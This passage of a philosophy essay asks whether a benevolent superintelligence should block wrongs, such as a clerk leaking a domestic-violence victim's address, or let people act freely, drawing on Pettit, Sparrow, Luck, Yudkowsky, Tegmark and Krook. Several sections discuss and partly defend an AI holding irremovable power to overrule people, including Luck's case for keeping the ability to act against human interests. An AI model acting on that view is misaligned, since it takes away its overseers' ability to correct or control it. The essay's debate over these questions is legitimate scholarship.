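A superintelligence that is right 99.5 percent of the time would face the same problem if it tried to be a benevolent Black. Suppose 100 clerks are evenly torn over a bribe like Marcus's. To be sure of preventing any sale by changing their minds in advance, the superintelligence would have to act on all 100, including about 50 who would have refused on their own. Black has no alternative, because he wants Jones to be the one who kills Smith. The superintelligence only needs Elena to be safe, so it can let each clerk decide and block the message if they send it.

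### What people think about perfect prediction

Studies of ordinary opinion also suggest that prediction worries people much less than interference. *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'* (Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter, 2014) described to participants a future technology that could predict every decision perfectly from earlier brain activity. Most participants still thought the people in the scenario had free will and were responsible, unless the technology could also manipulate them. The results were similar when the scenario stressed that the mind is physical, and when mind readers made the predictions instead.

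Nahmias and Thompson, in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, used a similar story about Jill, who wears a brain scanner for a month. Neuroscientists know how she will vote before she does, and they predict her attempts to trick them by changing her mind at the last second. Of 122 students, 91 percent agreed that she voted of her own free will, and 12 percent agreed that people would lack free will if the technology existed.

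It is less clear that the participants accepted the story. Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, gave people one of the original scenarios and then asked what Jill could have done. Again, 94 percent said that she chose freely. But 69 percent of them also said that she could still have voted for someone else after the brain activity that perfectly predicted her vote. They seem to have kept their belief in open choices and dropped the perfect prediction. When the neuroscientists in the story manipulated Jill's vote, everybody denied that it was free.

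The disagreement matters little for Marcus, since his predictor could be wrong. People who think perfect prediction is compatible with freedom should think imperfect prediction is too, and people who imagine that Jill could have surprised the neuroscientists are imagining something close to his situation. This doesn't show that he has libertarian free will, which depends on how his choices come about and not on what most people believe.

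Real neuroscience is still far from Jill's scanner. Nahmias (2015) points out that in experiments, early brain activity predicted a simple choice only about 10 percent better than a coin flip.

### From a risk to a known harm

Good prediction may leave Marcus free, but it changes what can justify letting him act. When the office hired him, it gave him access to the tenants' addresses. Suppose one clerk in 1,000 will at some point sell an address. The office might reasonably accept that risk, because clerks need to do their work without asking permission at every step, and tenants like Elena benefit from that work too.

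Defenders of the free will reply usually describe God this way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on divine providence, God is responsible for the risk he takes in creating free people, and they are responsible for the wrongs they do. Swinburne adds that much wrongdoing becomes very probable when there are many people over a long time, though God does not infallibly foresee any particular wrong.

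Swinburne recognizes that his theodicy works only if God is to some extent ignorant of what people will freely do. A God who knew this beforehand could often leave people free only when they would choose rightly, as in Lewis's selective freedom. A superintelligence is ignorant of people's choices in this way only when it can't predict them.

On Thursday the superintelligence is, say, 95 percent sure that Marcus will sell the address. The benefits of trusting clerks haven't changed since the office hired him, but the chance of harm has risen from 0.1 percent to 95 percent, and the person at risk is Elena. In Swinburne's terms, the expected value of leaving him alone has fallen sharply. If he had sold the address without warning, the office could have told her that it took a reasonable risk for everyone's sake, but the superintelligence would have to tell her that it expected her husband to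 get the address on Friday and did nothing.

Elena's safety is not worth more than the safety of tenants we can't identify beforehand. If there are 10,000 clerks, about 10 will sell an address, and the tenants they betray will be hurt just as badly as she would be. But protecting those tenants would mean taking the addresses away from all 10,000 clerks, about 9,990 of whom would never have misused them. Foresight lets us protect Elena by stopping one message, so other people have to give up less freedom for her safety.

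A defender of the freedom argument could object that if the superintelligence always acted on its foresight, nobody would have responsibility for anything serious. The objection is strongest for open choices, which the superintelligence foresees worst. If it is nearly certain that Marcus will send the address, the choice is hardly open, and letting the message through protects very little libertarian freedom. Kane might say that Marcus's earlier choices made him the kind of man who would sell it, but stopping the message would not undo those choices or his responsibility for them.

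If Marcus is evenly torn, he has more freedom to protect, but Elena has a 50 percent chance of finding her husband at the door. Hardly anyone would accept that risk to her so that a clerk could have a more serious decision to make. The superintelligence can also leave the decision to him by waiting until Friday evening and blocking the email only if he sends it.

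## Sparrow and Luck on a friendly super-AI that could overrule people

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that a friendly super-intelligent AI would take away people's freedom simply by being able to overrule them, even if it never did. Suppose the superintelligence lets Marcus send Elena's address out of respect for his freedom, and has treated every other clerk the same way for ten years, though everyone knows it could stop any message. Defenders of the freedom argument would say that Elena's danger at least serves a purpose, since Marcus and the other clerks remain free. In Sparrow's view, they are not free, because the superintelligence could stop them.

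Sparrow starts from a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if we are lucky, intelligent machines might keep us as pets. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, has said that we would want to be the family pet. Sparrow thinks being kept as pets would be a disaster. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, uses the example of a flight to explain why this disagreement matters. People board planes although some planes crash, because the best case is a safe arrival. If the best case were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, they could refuse to board without asking about the odds of a crash. Similarly, if life as a pet is the best we can hope for from a superintelligence and it is a bad life, we already know enough not to build one.

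### The horse with a loose rein

Sparrow relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who defends what he calls a republican theory of freedom. Pettit imagines a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes. He denies that the horse is free, because it goes where it likes only as long as the rider allows it. To be free, on his account, is to have no master, not even a lenient one. On his definition, how far one agent dominates another depends on three things:

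1. whether it is able to interfere with the other at all;
2. whether such interference would be arbitrary;
3. which of the other's choices it could affect.

Interference is arbitrary in this sense if the person subject to it has no reliable control over it, even if it is neither cruel nor random. A father who stops his grown daughter from marrying a drunk may love her and be right about the man, but he dominates her if she has no say in the matter. A law can restrict people without dominating them if the government has to justify it to them and they can remove the government from power.

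Pettit also proposes a rough test for domination, which he calls the eyeball test. Citizens who are safe from one another's arbitrary power can look each other in the eye, even if one is much richer, without the deference shown by people who live at someone else's mercy.

Sparrow argues that we should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us. A friendly super-AI would be able to interfere in our choices, and we would have no reliable control over whether it did. So it would dominate us, and we should not want it to exist.

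Sparrow considers several ways the AI's friendliness might help. It might interfere only for our good. He replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. It might ask us what we want and listen to our answers. But citizens can overthrow a government that fails to persuade them, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence. Its designers might make it unable to want to act against us. Sparrow doubts that they could, and he also doubts that something with such fixed desires would be an agent, which he thinks genuine intelligence requires. We also could not pass the eyeball test with it, because we would not be its equals.

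### Why holding back doesn't help

A libertarian about free will has no reason to accept any of this. If the superintelligence never uses its power, the libertarian can say that Marcus loses no freedom, just as the lock took none from Persson and Savulescu's man in the room. On Pettit's view, the unused power is enough to make Marcus unfree. The table compares the two kinds of freedom in three versions of the case.

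| What the superintelligence does | Marcus's libertarian freedom | Marcus's freedom in Pettit's sense |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody controls it, and it lets the email through | Untouched | Lost |
| Nobody controls it, and it blocks the email | He chose freely, but his choice has no effect | Lost |
| Citizens control it, and it blocks the email under a law that they made and can repeal | He chose freely, but his choice has no effect | Kept |

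A superintelligence that accepted the freedom argument would see a reason to let the email through. One that accepted Pettit's account would not, because Marcus is equally unfree whether or not it interferes. Control over the superintelligence would help him, and if people had that control, it could routinely block emails like his without dominating anyone.

Elena's position is worse. Her husband would like to decide where she lives and whom she sees, and if he finds her, she may again have no control over what he does. If the superintelligence lets the email through, she is at the mercy of both her husband and the superintelligence. Pettit's account therefore gives the superintelligence a reason to protect her, and no reason to let the email through for Marcus's sake.

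Suppose a country's law allows husbands to lock up their wives, and a woman there has a kind husband who would never do it. Most people would think she lacks something that repealing the law would give her, even if nothing in her marriage changed. She has as much libertarian free will as any woman elsewhere, so she must lack something else. On Pettit's account, which explains the case well, she is less free because her husband has the power to lock her up, even though he would never use it. So a superintelligence could respect free will perfectly and still leave people with a serious complaint.

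### Whether we should want God to exist

Luck replies that the same reasoning would make us hope that there is no God. He borrows Swinburne's conception of God as omnipotent, omniscient and perfectly free, from which Swinburne infers that God is perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in anybody's choices, and we would have no control over whether he did. This capacity is enough for the argument, even if God has never interfered.

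Luck then argues that each of Sparrow's points applies to God too. If the superintelligence's friendliness doesn't prevent domination, neither does God's goodness. God might take account of what people want, but they couldn't remove him if he stopped. Nobody can look God in the eye as an equal. The point about fixed desires works against Sparrow. God can't have immoral desires, yet few people conclude that he isn't an agent. You presumably can't form a desire to torture a child for fun, and you are still an agent.

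Luck says in a footnote that free will is necessary for the kind of control Pettit asks for but isn't enough for it, so a believer can't show that people have this control just by saying that God gave them the power to choose. This is right, since the horse could have free will and still have no say over its rider. So even if the free will defense explains why God permits wrongdoing, it doesn't answer the charge that he dominates the people he leaves free.

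The parallel is a problem only for people who would like God to exist. An admirer of Pettit who is relieved that there is no God can accept both conclusions. There is also a practical difference that Luck doesn't discuss. If God exists, people have always lived under his power, whereas a superintelligence would gain power over people who had lived without such a master. Someone could accept God's power and still refuse to create a superintelligence. But this is a reason against building one, and it doesn't settle whether a superintelligence that already exists should let Marcus's email through.

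### The alien civilizations and the cigarette burn

Luck rejects Sparrow's first premise, that we should want to be free. He describes two futures in which humanity builds a friendly super-AI and uses it to create technologies that transform human life. In both, people become decadent despite the AI's efforts, and eventually they fear the rest of the galaxy. To protect their luxury, they decide to strike first at every alien civilization that has a super-AI or is close to having one.

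Luck compares two futures. In one, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all sentient life everywhere. In the other, the AI can act against human interests when that is appropriate, and it stops humanity before the attack begins. Luck judges the second future better, even though the AI in it dominates us. He concludes that we should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate us for the right reasons. He thinks the best superintelligence would give us as much freedom as it could while keeping the ability to step in when that was right, which he calls optimal rather than maximal freedom.

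The judgment about the two futures is hard to resist, but Sparrow could accept it without giving up his premise. The aliens also have an interest in not being at somebody else's mercy. In the first future humanity ends up dominating every civilization it doesn't destroy, so a republican who counted everyone's freedom might prefer the second future too. The example refutes the idea that only human freedom matters. Sterba made a similar point about assaults, where both the attacker's and the victim's freedom are at stake.

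Luck thinks a superintelligence should allow some wrongs. He says it would be wrong to stop a parent from scolding a child slightly more harshly than the child deserved, because preventing that isn't worth compromising the parent's freedom to raise the child. But it would be right to stop the parent from burning the child with a cigarette as a punishment. Some cases in between are unclear, though fewer would be unclear to a superintelligence than to us.

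So Luck does give a superintelligence a reason to permit a wrong for the sake of freedom, but only a slight wrong. Like the bounded-range reply, his view leaves people room to act badly but rules out the worst acts. This reason fits poorly with Pettit's account of freedom. On that account, a superintelligence that could stop the scolding still dominates the parent even if it chooses not to, so its restraint doesn't protect the parent's freedom. Luck must therefore want to protect freedom in the ordinary sense, which requires only that nobody actually interferes.

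He could repair this. As he notes, Pettit thinks that freedom from domination comes in degrees, and that domination can cover more or fewer choices. A superintelligence that could interfere with burnings but not scoldings would dominate parents less than one that could interfere with both. To make people as free as possible in Pettit's sense, it would therefore have to give up powers, not just decline to use them. That would be difficult for an agent clever enough to win them back.

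Luck supports optimal freedom with Anca Gheaus's argument about parents. Parents have great power over their children, and the children can't control it. Gheaus argues that removing this power altogether would deprive children of adequate care, including intimacy with their parents, and that this care matters more than being free of the power. So parents may dominate their children, but only as much as good care requires. Luck uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible, not to claim that adults are like children.

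Parents' power is easier to accept than that of Luck's superintelligence, for two reasons. Children grow up, and part of a parent's job is to make that power unnecessary, whereas the superintelligence would hold its power over people permanently. Parents also have to answer to other adults, and in most countries a parent who burned a child would lose custody. Nobody could remove a superintelligence that turned out to be a bad guardian.

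### An operating system for the Solar System

Writers on AI had described friendly superintelligences in some detail long before Sparrow, and the wrongs each would permit show what its author thought freedom was for. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) proposed one called the Sysop, after the system operator who runs a computer network. It would act as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System and do whatever the inhabitants asked, unless that broke the rules protecting other people. It wouldn't kill someone on request, give anybody more than a fair share of resources, or upgrade people's minds against their will.

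Most of the time people need not notice the AI. Yudkowsky imagines a man who hates interference and can do anything he wants with the matter he owns, until he tries to turn some of it into a laser aimed at your house and gets an "illegal operation" error. The laser fails, like the wooden beam that C. S. Lewis imagined going soft in an attacker's hand, but the AI does not alter the man's mind.

The Sysop would let people do things that harm only themselves or those who consent. Two men who both wanted a duel could presumably fight one, but Carl couldn't poison Anton. The rules concern force and resources, so they presumably don't forbid ingratitude or unkindness. Yudkowsky would allow this freedom out of respect for each individual's will. He doesn't claim that it is valuable for people to be able to wrong each other. He also rejects the view, common in theodicies, that people need suffering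 in order to grow, and suggests that those who hold it have been living on Earth too long.

He has two reasons for wanting a single operating system. First, if many superintelligences each ran their own community, one of them would eventually be an aggressor, just as anyone who keeps turning over cards eventually reaches the ace of spades. Second, if every community had perfect defences, some ruling class could create and torture trillions of victims, and nobody could get in to stop it. The Gulag posed a similar problem, because the only authority in the country was the one committing the crime.

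Yudkowsky expects people to fear such a power, but he thinks the fear comes from experience of human rulers, and that an AI need not share their evolved tendency to abuse power. This doesn't answer Sparrow's objection, which isn't about abuse. Yudkowsky comes close to the objection when he writes that even if a friendly AI decided never to acquire so much power, the possibility would still exist. On Pettit's account that possibility is what matters, so an AI that declined to become the Sysop could dominate people almost as much as the Sysop would.

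### Help that leaves something to do

Eight years later, in *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky worried about help rather than force. He described two ways help from a much stronger agent can go wrong. It can be so thorough that the outcome no longer depends on what you choose, or you can come to think it so reliable that you stop trying.

Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 if left alone, so it gives you $250. You seem to have made 99.975 percent of the money yourself, but your work made no difference to the total, because the AI would have given you the whole million if it had predicted that you would do nothing. He compares this with an AI that gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do and leaves you to earn anything beyond that.

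| Policy | You work | You do nothing | What your work adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| It tops you up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| It gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |
| It gives you $250 whatever you do | $1,000,000 | $250 | $999,750 |

The AI that gives away a million helps far more than the one that tops you up, but controls your life less. If you work, the first and third policies lead to the same payment and the same total. They differ only in what the AI would have done if you hadn't, so he thinks people can reasonably care about how a helper decides as well as what it gives them.

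None of this depends on libertarian free will, and Yudkowsky calls the question of free will a confusion. His idea is much closer to Swinburne's idea of responsibility, since a helper that makes up for whatever Tom neglects is topping Ben up. It differs from Pettit's idea because Yudkowsky cares about what the AI would do if you acted differently, while Pettit cares about what it could do. The AI that gives $250 whatever you do would therefore satisfy Yudkowsky but not Pettit.

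His solution is a world with better rules that are stable and simple enough for people to understand and use. Gravity works the same way for everyone, so people learn how it works and design aeroplanes around it instead of praying for exceptions. A superintelligence could improve the rules and then leave people to arrange their own lives, "free of meddling gods". He compares this to judges following precedent, since people can plan only if they can predict what the courts will do.

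Such a world would permit any wrong that its rules didn't exclude, for the sake of predictability. A rule that no weapon works on a person might fit, though it would have to be simple enough for everyone to know where it applied. Elena is harder to protect this way, because the danger to her is an email with an address in it, and no simple law of nature would stop that email but let through one telling a plumber where to come. Protecting her requires someone to look at her case, which the proposal is designed to avoid. For Sparrow, the proposal has an advantage over the Sysop, provided that the superintelligence gives up the power to change the rules afterwards. But without that power, the superintelligence couldn't save the aliens.

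### A dictator, a hidden god and a gatekeeper

The physicist Max Tegmark described a dozen possible outcomes of superintelligence in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* summarises them. In the benevolent dictator scenario, everybody knows that the AI runs society and enforces strict rules. Most people approve, but their approval doesn't give them control. The only wrongs left are those the AI's rules don't cover. Sparrow also uses the phrase "benevolent dictator" for exactly what he objects to.

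In the protector god scenario, an AI with nearly unlimited knowledge and power tries to make people as happy as possible. It intervenes only in ways that preserve their feeling of controlling their own destiny, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. It would have to permit any wrong that it couldn't stop without spoiling that feeling or revealing itself. Like the freedom argument, this gives the AI a reason to let people do wrong, but the reason is their happiness, since people are happier when they feel in charge. That reason wouldn't rule out secretly controlling every choice if the AI could do so and leave the feeling intact. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky objects to such an arrangement because he wants to steer his own life, not merely believe that he does.

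The gatekeeper permits far more than either. It interferes only as much as it must to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence, so it would presumably stand by during murders, wars and the enslavement of whole peoples. Of these designs, it behaves most like the God of the free will defense, who also lets people commit nearly any crime. But it holds back because stopping murders isn't part of its one task, not because it values anyone's choices.

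### Handing over the decisions

In Tegmark's scenarios, as in Sparrow's argument, the superintelligence has power over people whether or not they want it to. People might also give up control gradually because the AI decides better than they do. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, considers an AI that acts in humanity's best interests. He argues that once it is much cleverer than we are, it makes little sense to keep choosing our own jobs, partners and politicians if we get worse results. As people hand over these choices, they lose the skills they would need to take them back. Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian for someone who can't manage their own affairs, but with all of humanity under guardianship.

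He holds that no reward can compensate for losing autonomy. He cites defenders of American slavery who claimed that slaves were happy, and the reply of Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. The example shows that comfort doesn't make up for having an owner. It less clearly applies to people who ask a superintelligence what to have for dinner and could stop asking at any time.

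Even if Krook is right that nothing could compensate for this loss, the loss gives a superintelligence no reason to let people harm others. A guardian takes over decisions about the ward's own life, such as where to live and how to spend money. A superintelligence that stops Marcus's email is not doing this, because whether Elena's husband learns where she is isn't a decision about Marcus's own life.

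A man who wants the AI to choose for him is a harder case. Suppose he asks it to decide whom he should marry and promises to go along with the answer. If it refuses, it overrules a choice about his own life, and if it agrees, it helps him lose the habit of choosing. To address Krook's concern about skills and Pettit's about control, the AI could give its opinion, make him explain what he wants from a marriage, and tell him that the decision is still his, so that he remains able to ignore the advice and to manage without it.
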